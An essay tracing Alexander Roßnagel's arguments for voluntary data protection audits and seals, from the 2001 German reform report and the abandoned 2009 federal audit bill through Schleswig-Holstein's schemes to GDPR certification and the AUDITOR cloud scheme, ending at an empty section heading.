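# Alexander Roßnagel on data protection audits, certification and seals

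## Why Roßnagel wanted the market to reward data protection

Alexander Roßnagel is a German law professor at the University of Kassel and the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. *Prof. Dr. jur. Alexander Roßnagel*, a University of Kassel staff profile, lists him as one of the three founders of its research centre for information systems design in 2005. According to ZEVEDI, a Hessian research network on digitalisation, data protection oversight became his main profession in March 2021. From May to December 2024 he chaired the joint conference of Germany's independent data protection authorities (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2024). His authority's organisation chart of 20 August 2026 still lists him as head (HBDI, 2026).

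Since about 2000, Roßnagel has argued that data protection law should offer incentives as well as prohibitions and penalties. In his view, organisations that handle personal data well should benefit, such as by gaining customers or public contracts, and an independent examiner should determine which organisations qualify.

### The right, the technology and the two kinds of check

Data protection rests on the right to informational self-determination, which the Federal Constitutional Court derived from the German constitution in its 1983 census judgment. The right entitles people to decide, in principle, who may learn and use their personal data. *Datenschutz im Internet* (2002), an essay Roßnagel wrote with the Dresden computer scientist Andreas Pfitzmann, stresses that this right has limits. A legislature may restrict it to protect life and freedom, provided that the restriction suits its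 purpose, intrudes as little as possible and burdens people no more than the danger justifies.

Roßnagel and Pfitzmann worried that once personal data exist somewhere on the internet, the person concerned can no longer control them effectively, let alone force their deletion. That leaves only the choice of whether such data are created at all. Their solution was system data protection, in which engineers build a system so that it can process only the data the law allows, and as little as possible. For instance, a machine that takes coins and prints an anonymous train ticket holds no travel history that anyone could misuse. They also favoured this approach because protective technology works across borders, unlike national law, and because technology companies usually respond to new technical threats faster than parliaments do.

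Buyers cannot see from outside how well their data is protected, so someone has to check. A data protection audit (*Datenschutzaudit*) is a voluntary outside check of an organisation. If the auditor finds that the organisation's way of managing data protection is fit to bring continual improvement, the organisation may advertise with an audit mark. Product certification is an independent finding that hardware, software or a service meets set criteria. In both cases, the visible mark is the seal. The distinction matters in use because a hospital can buy certified record-keeping software and then let the whole ward share one password, while an audited firm may run ordinary software with great care. Anyone who designs such a scheme has to decide what the examiner looks at, against what standard, who the examiner is, and what reward follows.

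### The 2001 report

Roßnagel's proposals reached the federal government through an expert report, *Modernisierung des Datenschutzrechts*, which he wrote with Pfitzmann and Hansjürgen Garstka, then Berlin's data protection commissioner. Garstka's office described the background in its annual report for 2001, which is printed with the state government's replies in the Senat von Berlin's *Stellungnahme des Senats zum Bericht des Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit* (2002). Germany was more than two years late in adopting the 1995 European data protection directive, so the federal government pushed through a draft that it had inherited and knew to be inadequate. The amended Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) took effect in May 2001. At the same time, the government asked the three experts to outline a proper reform, the "second stage", for the Interior Ministry.

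The report mainly aimed to make data protection law simpler and easier to understand, and to match it to the risks of new kinds of data processing. To simplify the law, the experts wanted one general statute to replace rules spread over hundreds of special laws, with exceptions only where a field such as security needed them. They also wanted lighter rules for purely technical processing, such as machines passing data to one another, as long as the operator keeps the data to a minimum, uses them for nothing else and deletes them immediately. They wanted consent to become the normal basis for processing, with safeguards for people who can hardly refuse, such as employees.

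Audits belonged to the second aim. The experts wanted the law to require and encourage protective technology through product requirements, certification, and a duty on public bodies to give such technology priority. They also wanted organisations to be able to have their data protection audited. This needed a separate statute, which section 9a of the BDSG already pointed to. Garstka's office thought the statute could follow shortly, without waiting for the rest of the reform.

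The authors finished the report in September 2001, the month of the 11 September attacks. They handed it over only on 12 November, because a public launch seemed badly timed while politicians were treating data protection as an obstacle to security. Within days of the attacks, the interior minister had called for loosening data protection wherever it shielded terrorists, and on 7 December the Bundestag passed a broad counter-terrorism act. In June 2002 the Senat von Berlin called the report an important contribution but declined to assess its proposals individually. Schaar (2010), then federal data protection commissioner, wrote in *Ein Datenschutzrecht für das 21. Jahrhundert* that the attacks had abruptly ended the preparations for the second stage.

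That explains the autumn of 2001 well enough, but it only weakly explains a standstill of nearly ten years. Roßnagel later gave a different reason why reform was difficult. Everyone has some interest in data protection, but such general interests are hard to organise, while firms that expect to lose from a reform lobby effectively. He was referring to the 2009 amendments, when even limited corrections met strong resistance. If he is right, the second stage would have been difficult even without the attacks.

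### From prohibition to self-interest

The market argument appears briefly in the 2002 essay and more fully in Roßnagel (2011), in *Modernes Datenschutzrecht in Europa*, a speech he gave in Berlin on 28 January 2011. Put together, the two texts yield this argument:

1. Bans, and checks after the event, do not protect informational self-determination well enough.
2. Protection must therefore sit in the technology, and for that the law needs the cooperation of those who develop, design and use it.
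3. They will cooperate only if they gain by it.
4. Data protection becomes a gain when firms can advertise it and win business with it.
5. So the law should provide audits and certificates that make good data protection visible, and attach rewards to them.

In the speech, Roßnagel used a history of computing to argue against relying on bans. In the 1970s data processing took place in computer centres, and people mostly knew who held what data about them. The internet brought data trails that nobody could follow, although people could still disconnect. Once sensors are built into cars, homes and everyday objects, they no longer can. Nobody will read a thousand privacy notices a day, and there is a reason to store everything on a device that serves as its owner's memory, so the old legal principles of transparency and necessity become less effective. Technical limits have an advantage here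 over rules of conduct, which people can break.

The claim that designers cooperate only for gain is less secure, because the law can also compel them, and Roßnagel asked for this in the same speech. He observed that organisations that process data can only use the technology on sale, so rules addressed to them alone don't reach many of the important decisions. He wanted manufacturers to be required to test whether their products allow lawful processing, document those tests for certain systems, warn buyers of the remaining risks, and ship products with protective default settings. He criticised the European Commission's reform plans of the time for placing no such demands on manufacturers.

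Duties and rewards are compatible if they serve different purposes. A statute can require a safe default setting because an inspector can check for it. It can hardly prescribe the most data-sparing design for a product that nobody has invented yet, so letting designers profit from finding one is more useful there than threatening them with fines. Roßnagel did not make this distinction explicitly, but the speech is consistent if read this way.

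Roßnagel and Pfitzmann also wrote that real or feared misuse of data was a decisive obstacle to electronic commerce, and that good protection would bring acceptance and a competitive edge. They gave no measurement of how much business a firm gains from good protection, although their whole argument depends on the size of that gain.

In 2002, Roßnagel and his co-authors named three rewards. An audited organisation could use its audit mark in competition, and public bodies would have to prefer certified products in their purchasing. The third, which they suggested only for consideration, was relief from some legal requirements for organisations that make their processing highly transparent, pass an audit or use certified products. In 2011 Roßnagel kept audits, certificates and public contracts as incentives and added published privacy statements and rankings that compare firms, but he no longer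 listed legal relief for audited firms. He did not say why, though this reward had always differed from the others in who bears the consequences. Customers pay for a mark and taxpayers pay for a purchasing preference, but if a regulator relaxes duties because of a careless audit, the people whose data are at stake suffer. With the other rewards in place, he expected designers to reach the goals of data protection "almost by themselves".

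### What an audit has to earn

A hypothetical software firm that pays €50,000 for an audit and keeps a 25% margin on its sales needs €200,000 of extra sales to recover the fee. That means growth of 20% for a firm with a turnover of €1 million, but only 0.2% for one with €100 million, so a mark with a fixed price favours large firms. If the audit finds real faults, fixing them costs more than the fee. A firm that has to spend another €100,000 on rebuilding its systems needs €600,000 of extra sales in total.

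If public offices prefer certified products, a firm can recover the cost of certification even if no private customer notices the seal. Suppose the same €50,000 buys a product certificate, the proof to which Roßnagel and Pfitzmann tied the preference, and the firm bids each year for ten public contracts worth €200,000 each. Normally it wins two. If the preference brings it a third, the certificate has paid for itself within the year. The advantage shrinks as rivals get certified too. Once every bidder holds the certificate, the firm is back to two contracts and has still spent the €50,000. Firms then need the certificate just to compete and no longer gain from it, though this may suit the state very well because public offices now run better software.

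If the examiner finds its faults, a careless firm needs €600,000 of new business, while a careful firm with nothing to rebuild needs €200,000. If the examiner hardly looks, both firms pay the same fee, and the careless firm may want the seal more because it has more distrust to overcome.

### When a seal attracts the wrong firms

Economists call this adverse selection: buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad, and the bad ones come forward in disproportionate numbers. Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School looked for it among American website seals. A seal is informative, as Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, showed from Bayes' rule, only if

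P(trustworthy | seal) > P(trustworthy | no seal).

A site with the seal must be more likely to deserve trust than a site without it. This condition fails if adverse selection is strong.

Edelman measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its automated systems gave a fresh email address to every web form they found and counted the messages that followed. They also used isolated virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware, and they looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman matched these ratings with the membership lists of two seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine's privacy seal, for roughly half a million of the most visited sites.

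| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy among them | Share | Share among sites without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A site with the TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. This link held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type of domain, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The second comparison answers the objection that complicated sites have more ways to fail a test.

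TRUSTe had poor incentives, since firms paid up to $7,999 a year for the seal and it earned nothing by refusing them. It relied largely on applicants' own statements and on complaints from users. None of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 led it to require a change from a member. Edelman also examined older membership lists, assuming that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. He attributes this to respectable founding members giving the seal a good name, which later and worse members could benefit from as long as users were slow to learn.

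TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of these findings, replying that an average of 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements may be true and the findings still hold, because if the applicants are bad enough, rejecting 12% of them still leaves a group worse than the sites that never applied. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor did not test what TRUSTe promised. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking any TRUSTe rule. Edelman granted this but answered that users read a seal as a general sign of decent conduct. His figures therefore establish that the seal misled people who took it for a sign of safety, but not that members broke its rules.

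BBBOnLine is the more interesting case for Roßnagel because it checked applicants more closely and required a satisfactory complaints record. Edelman credited it with limited positive value, but the evidence for that is weak. The advantage rests on three bad sites and is not statistically significant in his regressions. Among the more complex sites, the coefficient he reported is negative, though also not significant. The seal also stayed small. It had issued 631 certificates, processed applications slowly, and later closed to new applicants.

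Roßnagel and Pfitzmann did ask, in 2002, for certification that people can trust. If taken seriously, that demand addresses Edelman's objection, because a check that careless firms cannot pass keeps the inequality true. But asking for trustworthy certification doesn't explain how to achieve it, and neither the essay nor the 2011 speech settles who pays and supervises the examiner, or what happens after a wrong certificate. Edelman suggested liability for certifiers who fall short of reasonable care, publication of complaints, and possibly government oversight. The lawsuits by competitors that Roßnagel called for in 2011 might also help, if an honest rival could use them to challenge an undeserved seal.

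Rewarding certified firms makes these gaps more serious. If a state gives certified firms preference in public purchasing before it has secured strict examination, it also increases the reward for careless firms that can get a certificate. Public buyers can, however, read the criteria behind a seal and refuse a weak one, which ordinary website visitors seldom do. Much therefore depends on whether purchasing officers read the criteria or accept seals without checking them.

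## Designing a voluntary audit, and why no federal law followed

Purchasing officers can check a seal's criteria only if those criteria are clear. Roßnagel set out his proposal in a 162-page book, *Datenschutzaudit* (2000), whose subtitle means "concept, implementation, statutory regulation". Of his audit's four design choices (object, standard, examiner and reward), the standard is the distinctive one because it requires continual improvement rather than a fixed level of protection.

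### An audit of management

The standard resembles that of the EU's environmental audit scheme, EMAS, which dates from 1993. Most legal writers at the time wanted to adapt the environmental audit to data protection, according to Kladroba, in *Datenschutzaudit in Unternehmen*. Under EMAS a firm goes through these steps:

1. It adopts an environmental policy.
2. It takes stock of its effects on the environment.
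3. It sets itself targets and gives named staff the job of reaching them.
4. It audits its own progress.
5. It prepares an environmental statement for the public.
6. An accredited outside verifier examines the management system and the statement.
7. A public body registers the firm, which may then advertise that it takes part.

After that the cycle starts again with new targets.

A data protection audit on this pattern might go as follows at a mail-order firm. The firm takes stock and finds that it still holds the addresses of people who ordered once, ten years ago. It sets a target of deleting such records after three years and puts someone in charge. During its internal audit, it finds that the marketing department has kept a copy. The firm corrects this and reports it, and the outside examiner checks samples to see whether the report is true. The examiner judges whether the firm finds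 and corrects its own faults, so not everything has to be in order.

Environmental managers can report emissions in tonnes, so anyone can see a year later whether they have fallen. Data protection has no such unit. A firm that stores fewer records, for example, may still combine them in more intrusive ways.

Roßnagel (2001), in *Datenschutzaudit in Japan*, also looked at a country that already had a scheme. Japan's PrivacyMark, which began in 1998, is awarded to organisations, as his audit mark would be. Since 1999 it has been based on an industrial standard for an organisation's data protection programme. EMAS adds an externally verified public statement, so customers can follow the targets as well as see the mark.

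### Section 9a and the 2009 bill

In May 2001 the legislature put the audit into the BDSG as section 9a. The section allowed suppliers of data processing systems and organisations that process data to have independent, approved experts assess their data protection concept and technical equipment, and to publish the result, in order to improve data protection and data security. Its second sentence left the criteria, the procedure and the approval of the experts to a separate statute, so the federal audit could not operate until that statute existed.

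The Interior Ministry's draft of September 2007 would have awarded the certificate for obeying the law. The German Association for Data Protection, a campaign group, objected. Its deputy chair, Schuler (2007), wrote in *Stellungnahme zum Bundesdatenschutzauditgesetz* that a certificate for not breaking the law carried the wrong message and had no value for consumers. In the summer of 2008 an illegal trade in personal data, including bank account details, came to light. The ministry held a summit in September and had a new draft in October, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes und zur Regelung des Datenschutzaudits* (2008), which would have replaced section 9a of the BDSG with a full audit act. The government's bill followed early in 2009 as Bundestag paper 16/12011. By then the ministry had changed the standard, and the seal was meant for firms that did more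 than the law requires.

Under the bill, an examiner would have reviewed a firm's data protection concept or, for suppliers, the information technology they sold. The scheme would have been open only to organisations that compete with one another, which excluded most federal authorities. A committee of eighteen from public authorities, companies and associations would have written guidelines that went beyond the law. Private "control bodies" would have done the checking. The federal data protection commissioner would have approved these bodies, the states would have supervised them, and the firms they checked would have paid them.

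The reward was a seal, which a firm could have used before any inspection. The firm would only have had to notify the federal commissioner, declare that it met the requirements and submit to a control body. The control body would have carried out the first inspection once it was able to, with no fixed deadline. From the third inspection onwards, up to 18 months could have passed between visits.

### The hearing of 23 March 2009

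Ten experts gave evidence to the Bundestag's Interior Committee (Bundestag, *Öffentliche Anhörung von Sachverständigen*, 2009). Hans Peter Bull, a former federal data protection commissioner, thought the ministry had chosen the wrong standard. His *Stellungnahme zu dem Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Regelung des Datenschutzaudits* (2009) argued that as long as a relevant share of firms do not even obey the law, it would already be a great step forward if someone trustworthy established which ones do. Much of data protection law consists of broad clauses that lawyers interpret differently, so a firm cannot simply tell from the statute what compliance means, and an independent finding that it complies is worth having.

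Bull also thought the ministry had to adopt an awkward design because the audit required more than the law did. Someone had to write rules that were stricter than the statute but did not have the force of law, and he doubted that a committee of officials and business representatives had the legitimacy to do so. He would have let firms compete to devise improvements and had an independent body test each one. The legislature could later make the best of them general law.

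Karin Schuler, again for the Association for Data Protection, read the same bill in the opposite way. In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*, Schuler (2009) pointed out that the law already required what the bill prescribed for the guidelines, such as security measures, transparency and keeping data to a minimum, although the bill gave the impression of a high standard. In her view, the seal would in effect certify compliance with the law.

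Bull and Schuler could disagree about this because the standard did not exist yet. The ministry had stated a goal and left the content to a committee that nobody had appointed. Peter Gola, chairman of a professional association for data protection, asked at the hearing who would decide what a firm must do beyond what the law required. He doubted that any committee could write guidelines specific enough for every kind of business.

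Schuler's other main complaint was about the checks. A control body would have had to refuse the seal to a client that failed the audit and still charge it, and she expected the body to overlook the failings instead. It would also have had to accept every applicant, so with rising demand and a fixed staff it would have examined complicated cases superficially. And a firm could have had one marginal part of its business audited, then let the public believe that the seal covered all of it.

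Schleswig-Holstein's data protection authority, known as ULD, had been auditing and certifying since 2001 and had more practical experience than anyone else involved. Its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf der Bundesregierung eines Gesetzes zur Regelung des Datenschutzaudits* (2009) objected mainly that the bill used the same audit for organisations and products. Every applicant had to comply with the rules on company data protection officers, which makes sense for an organisation but has no bearing on the quality of software. An organisation can also correct a fault that an inspector finds in a running procedure, whereas a faulty program may already sit on thousands of computers whose owners cannot repair it. Products therefore need to be checked before they are sold, but the bill provided for a check afterwards.

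The most favourable of these witnesses was Peter Schaar, then federal commissioner, whose office would have approved the control bodies. In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf zur Regelung des Datenschutzaudits* (2009), he agreed that stricter laws and stronger supervision were necessary but would not change how firms behave unless firms also gained by it. He saw permanent control as an advantage over Schleswig-Holstein's seal, which recorded only that a product had passed at one moment. The federal seal would have shown that a firm kept to a standard over time, and the committee could have raised that standard as technology changed. Gola, in *Stellungnahme zu dem Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Regelung des Datenschutzaudits*, also welcomed repeated checks matched to the risk.

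According to ULD, the government also justified the high standard in its explanatory memorandum, warning that a seal for mere compliance might devalue the supervisory authorities' checks and put firms under pressure to have themselves audited. ULD replied that a certified product only makes lawful use possible, so the authorities would still have to check what people actually do with it.

Permanent control is a fair answer to the criticism that audits are snapshots, but it doesn't cover the period before the first inspection. The bill's critics and its most sympathetic witness agreed on this flaw. Schaar conceded it, and expected short-lived internet firms to advertise with the seal, close before anyone inspected them, and start again under another name. Bull called awarding the seal before an inspection a cardinal error. The organic farming rules, which the ministry had used as its model,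 had no such gap.

### How the bill ended

In March 2009 the Interior Committee unanimously backed a resolution welcoming the audit bill, which the Bundestag had demanded in earlier resolutions. A few months later the same committee recommended deleting Article 1, which contained the entire audit act, and passing the rest as an act amending data protection provisions. According to the recommendation, printed as Bundestag paper 16/13657, the administrative costs of the audit act would no longer arise. The Bundestag passed the shortened bill in July. Section 9a stayed in the BDSG, without the statute it required, until the GDPR displaced the old act in 2018. Kinast and Schröder (2012) could cite audit regulations from Bremen and Schleswig-Holstein, but no federal ones.

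Roßnagel was not among the ten experts. His 2011 complaint about business lobbying concerned the 2009 amendments generally, but it fits the audit less well than the other half of the bill, which restricted the use of addresses for advertising. Magazine publishers and mail-order firms fought those restrictions hard, and the mail-order association said they put up to €100 billion of annual turnover at risk. Many of the strongest objections to the audit came from people who wanted one, and Schuler wrote that dropping the act altogether would serve the cause better. Lobbying may have made it easier to delete the audit, but the design had lost its natural supporters before the committee voted.

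### Can a seal reward obedience to the law?

Schuler's association put a dilemma to the ministry in 2007, and she repeated it almost word for word in 2009:

1. Suppose most firms break data protection law. Then the state should make certification compulsory, so that they start to obey. The certificate confirms compliance, and since every firm must have one, it gives nobody an advantage.
2. Suppose instead that firms generally obey. Then certification can be voluntary, but it gives an advantage only if the standard lies clearly above the law.

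The ministry's drafts met opposite objections. In 2007 it offered a voluntary seal for complying with data protection law, which the association called worthless. In 2009 it promised a seal for doing more than the law required, and Bull and the ULD replied that too many firms did not yet comply.

The first half is weaker. The state need not make certification compulsory just because most firms break the law, and that is when a voluntary compliance seal is most informative. Suppose 100 programs for keeping patient records are on sale, only 40 permit lawful use, and a strict examiner has certified 20 of those 40. A hospital that buys a certified program gets a lawful one. If it picks from the other 80, of which 20 are lawful, its chance of getting a lawful one is 25%. If 90 of the 100 programs were lawful and 20 had the seal, the chance among the rest would be 70 in 80, or 87.5%, and the seal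 would be much less useful.

ULD's experience suggests that buyers were closer to the first case. It knew of many products that nobody could use lawfully, because they kept no proper logs or could not delete individual records. Some of these products held more than half of their market segment. ULD did not name or count them, so the 40 in the example is not an estimate.

Schuler herself had supplied another argument against the first half. In a 2007 article with Volker Hammer, which she attached to her opinion, she listed firms that hand data processing to a contractor among those who might value a certificate. The BDSG required these firms to make sure that the contractor was suitable. Proof of plain compliance was worth money to them because it would spare them much of that work. The article also called the German "tested safety" mark for appliances a successful model. That mark certifies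 that a product meets statutory safety requirements. Bull recommended the same principle to the committee.

The second half is more convincing. A firm can exceed the law in one respect and break it in another, for example by encrypting everything while storing far more than it needs. An examiner must therefore check compliance before certifying that a firm goes beyond the law, which makes the higher seal more expensive. The bill did not guarantee even compliance, since a firm could have kept its seal after moderately serious violations.

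Roßnagel's standard may solve this problem because it looks at whether a firm is improving. The law sets a level that a firm must reach but does not usually require it to set itself new targets every year, so a mark for doing this rewards something that competitors who merely comply do not offer. The standard would have answered Gola's question, because each firm sets its own targets and the examiner judges whether it pursues them, so no committee needs to define how much more than the law requires is enough.

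Buyers, however, mostly want to know a firm's current level of protection. Suppose firm A passes 50 out of 100 checks and improves by five a year, while firm B passes 90 and improves by one. If the examiner looks only at improvement, A deserves the mark more than B, but A's customers get worse protection than B's for ten years. Hammer and Schuler insisted that certificates must be comparable, so that a firm with the mark is at least as good as the others that have it. A standard based only on improvement does not meet this requirement.

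The obvious solution is to require firms to comply with the law as a minimum and to improve their data protection beyond it. The mark then clearly means that a firm obeys the law and is improving, which avoids both halves of the dilemma. But compliance still has to be checked, and the cost of checking it is hardest on small firms.

The whole dispute arose from different readings of one word in section 9a, which allowed audits in order to "improve" data protection. The ministry took this to mean protection beyond what the law required. Bull took it to mean that more firms would actually obey the law, and by Roßnagel's standard it means a continuing process. Parliament had enacted the word in 2001 without choosing among these meanings, each of which requires a different examination.

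### What Schleswig-Holstein did

While the federal bill was being drafted, Schleswig-Holstein ran two separate schemes under its own data protection act. Public bodies in the state could have ULD audit their procedures, and suppliers could obtain a seal for IT products. The federal bill combined the two. The table compares the state's product seal with Roßnagel's audit and the federal bill.

| | What the examiner looks at | Standard | Examiner | Reward |
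|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roßnagel's audit | Management of data protection | Fit to bring continual improvement | Independent outsider | Audit mark for advertising |
| 2009 bill | Data protection concepts and information technology | Guidelines meant to exceed the law | Private control body, paid by the applicant | Seal before the first inspection |
| Schleswig-Holstein product seal | Information technology products | Compliance with the law | Recognised expert, then ULD | Seal after the check, and preference in public purchasing |

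A supplier that wanted the product seal went to an expert recognised by ULD. The expert tested the product and wrote a report, paying particular attention to how little data the product needed, how secure it was and how it served the rights of the people concerned. ULD awarded the seal only after reviewing the report. It also published a short version of the report so that competitors and critics could challenge the result.

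ULD considered the second review essential. It had found that even committed and qualified experts were often unaware of current requirements, and it feared that private examiners would issue cheap certificates as favours if they made the final decision. Edelman's findings on American website seals give that fear some support. With the second review, the applicant still has an interest in a lenient expert, but the expert does not make the final decision on the certificate.

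Each audit of a public body began with an agreement. In May 2004, for example, ULD and the municipality of Timmendorfer Strand agreed on an audit of the security and regularity of the municipality's internal data processing. ULD had completed 23 such audits by October 2008, according to its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Datenschutzauditgesetz* (2008). They had removed defects, some serious, in security and data protection management. A result expired after two or three years, and the follow-up audit covered any changes in the law, the organisation or the technology. This partly answers Schaar's complaint about snapshots, and ULD wanted firms to report major changes even earlier.

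Twenty-three audits in over seven years is about three a year, in a state with more than a thousand municipalities. ULD attributed the low number to its limited capacity and said that demand was high. Even so, the figure shows how slowly a careful public examiner works. It is also weak evidence for or against Roßnagel's market argument, because municipalities do not compete for residents.

The product seal comes closer to testing that argument. State authorities had to give certified products priority when buying, which made a compliance seal valuable even if private customers did not care about it. ULD reported that suppliers valued the seal mainly because a public authority reliably confirmed that their product was lawful. Microsoft had two products certified to improve its chances on the European market, although Schleswig-Holstein is a small customer. This is evidence that firms wanted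 the seal, but ULD did not measure what they earned from it and, as the scheme's owner, had reason to describe it favourably.

Demand also encouraged ULD to develop a European version, EuroPriSe, which it did from mid-2007 to early 2009 with EU funding and partners in eight countries. It then offered EuroPriSe for a fee, and a private company took it over in 2014. The state act behind the two original schemes lasted until May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply with its own rules on certification.

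## Getting a service certified under Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR

The GDPR gave every EU country a legal basis for data protection certificates, which Germany had never managed to complete at federal level. Article 42 governs the certificates and Article 43 the bodies that issue them. Certification is voluntary, as in Roßnagel's plans, but a firm can apply only after several other organisations have done their part. The full sequence is:

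1. A scheme owner, such as a company or an association, writes the criteria and the rules for checking them.
2. A supervisory authority approves the criteria, after an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities sit together. If the scheme is to award a European seal, the EDPB approves the criteria itself.
3. A certification body obtains accreditation, which lasts up to five years.
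4. The certification body examines the applicant's service against the criteria.
5. The body informs the supervisory authority and issues a certificate for up to three years. It keeps checking, and must withdraw the certificate if the service no longer meets the criteria.

In Germany, the national accreditation body, DAkkS, and the supervisory authority jointly accredit certification bodies. Under the DSK's *Zertifizierungskriterien Version 3.0* (2025), the German authorities' joint requirements, DAkkS must first check whether the scheme is suitable.

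### What a certificate is worth in law

A certificate is evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that the processing complies with the GDPR. A firm that hands personal data to a processor must choose one that offers sufficient guarantees, and under Article 28 it can point to the processor's certificate to help show that it did. Hammer and Schuler expected in 2007 that such firms would value certificates.

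An authority considering a fine must also take certification into account. Sunyaev, Lins and Teigeler (2024) call certification a mitigating factor in *AUDITOR*, the final report on a German certification scheme for cloud services. That is a generous reading, because Article 83 only requires "due regard" and does not promise a lower fine. An authority might show little leniency to a firm that ignored the rules it had advertised.

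The certificate holder remains fully responsible for its processing. If a certified host leaks data, the data protection authority can still investigate and fine it, and the people affected can claim damages.

The GDPR also sets out the consequences for a careless certification body, which Roßnagel's early texts had left open. An authority can order the body to withdraw a certificate or not to issue it. The body can also lose its accreditation, and with it its business, and it risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover. Leniency is now riskier, but the temptation that Schuler described in 2009 remains because the applicant still pays the certification body.

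### Processing operations instead of audits and products

The GDPR differs from Roßnagel's plans mainly in what the examiner looks at.

| | Roßnagel's audit | Roßnagel's product certification | GDPR certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the examiner looks at | Management of data protection | Hardware, software or a service | Processing operations |
| Standard | Fit to bring continual improvement | Set data protection criteria | Compliance with the GDPR, spelled out in approved criteria |
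| Examiner | Independent outsider | Independent examiner | Accredited certification body or supervisory authority |
| Reward | Audit mark for advertising | Seal, and preference in public purchasing | Seal, evidence of compliance, and a factor in fines |

A processing operation is anything an organisation does with personal data, such as collecting, storing or deleting them. *AUDITOR-Kriterienkatalog* (Roßnagel, Sunyaev and colleagues, 2019), the scheme's catalogue of criteria, divides each operation into the data, the technical systems and the procedures around them. All three together must satisfy the GDPR.

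This excludes some of the firms that Roßnagel most wanted to reach. A software maker that sells hospitals a program to run on their own servers processes no patient data, so it cannot get a certificate for the program. If it hosts the same program for the hospitals, it becomes a processor and can have the hosting certified. In 2011 Roßnagel complained that data protection law did not reach manufacturers, and Article 42 has changed little about that.

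The standard for certification is compliance with the law, as Bull had recommended to the Bundestag. The examination also covers the provider's management system, but a good system is not enough for a certificate. AUDITOR has a chapter of criteria on management systems, which requires the provider to check regularly whether it still meets the catalogue. The provider need not set itself new targets every year.

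### Did Roßnagel influence the GDPR?

According to Sunyaev and colleagues, Roßnagel's department at Kassel first proposed a data protection audit in a report for the federal research ministry in 1995/96, about two decades before the EU adopted the GDPR. Under Article 42, as in his proposals, an organisation can volunteer to be checked by an independent examiner and can then advertise with a seal.

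The resemblance has other possible explanations in the history of the text. The European Commission announced in November 2010 that it would look into EU privacy seals. By then the EU had paid for EuroPriSe, which grew out of Schleswig-Holstein's product seal. The Commission's draft of January 2012 only encouraged certification and left the details for later. In March 2014 the European Parliament wanted supervisory authorities to certify firms for a fee, and negotiators then developed the system of accredited private bodies. Roßnagel's ideas may have reached Brussels through the German schemes, but none of these steps shows that they did. The final text also differs from his audit in what is assessed and the standard applied, which makes direct borrowing less likely.

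Roßnagel helped apply Article 42 as first author of the criteria catalogue for the AUDITOR certification scheme. The University of Kassel led the work on the criteria and on what the scheme certifies.

Roßnagel had a mixed view of the GDPR. From 2016 he criticised it for being so neutral towards technology that it did not address the particular risks of big data, cloud computing and artificial intelligence. The certification articles have the same weakness. *European Cloud Service Data Protection Certification*, a book chapter from the AUDITOR project, points out that they contain no criteria of their own. But a scheme owner can write criteria for a single technology, a possibility that *Die Zertifizierung von Cloud-Diensten nach der DSGVO* (Maier, Lins, Teigeler and colleagues, 2019), a paper Roßnagel co-wrote, attributes to Articles 42 and 43. Certification could therefore supply some of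 the detail he found lacking in the regulation.

### A cloud provider applies to AUDITOR

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Kassel led the consortium that developed AUDITOR, with money from the federal economics ministry. The scheme belongs to Trusted Cloud, an industry network that licenses it to any accredited certification body.

Suppose a company hosts patient records for doctors' practices and wants a certificate. It first agrees with the certification body on which operations the examination will cover. It cannot leave out a risky one, such as the link through which laboratories send test results. The examination also covers the data the company needs for its own contracts and bills, such as the practices' bank details and login times. The company is the controller for these data.

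However, the certificate covers only processing that the contract requires, as the EDPB notes in its *Stellungnahme 7/2024 zum Beschlussentwurf der deutschen Aufsichtsbehörde Nordrhein-Westfalen über die Zertifizierungskriterien* (2024). If the company also analysed the login data for marketing, the certification body would not have examined that.

The company then chooses one of three protection classes, for normal, high or very high needs. Patient data belong in the highest. Three of the requirements it would meet are these:

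- **The contract.** The company's agreement with each practice must state the nature and purpose of the processing, the types of data and the groups of people concerned.
- **The data protection officer.** The company must have appointed a qualified person. The examiner looks for the appointment in documents such as the privacy policy or the job description, and for the qualification in CVs and course certificates.
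- **The logs.** In the highest class, the company must rule out tampering with its log files with sufficient certainty. It must be able to detect every manipulation afterwards, and if possible every attempt.

The consortium derived such criteria with KORA, a method for turning law into technical design that Roßnagel helped develop in the early 1990s. Its four steps might apply to the logs as follows. Article 32 of the GDPR requires secure processing, so the company must be able to establish who changed a record. This leads to the criterion that its logs must be reliable. The technical goal is to make any change to a log visible, and one design proposal is to copy each entry immediately to a second machine that the administrators cannot edit.

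The strictness of the criteria was disputed. In the draft sent to the EDPB, some criteria required only "minimum protection" that would make deliberate interference harder. The EDPB feared that certification bodies would apply such wording inconsistently, and it wanted proof that the measures guarantee protection. But no measure can rule out every break-in, so examiners would still have to judge how much protection is enough.

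The certification body reads the documents, tests the systems and visits the site. It must not have advised the company beforehand. After it reviews its findings and makes a decision, it must inform the supervisory authority at least a week before issuing the certificate. It then returns at least once a year, and when it has reason to suspect a problem.

The consortium tested the procedure in the summer of 2019 with three small and medium-sized providers, spending two days on site with each. These were trials and produced no valid certificates, but they showed that an examination is affordable only if the provider prepares thorough documentation in advance. Under AUDITOR, some existing certificates also count as part of the evidence, which saves costs. An accredited certificate for the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 is one example. A provider that builds on a certified platform does not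 need the platform examined again.

### Why the customer's duties stay outside

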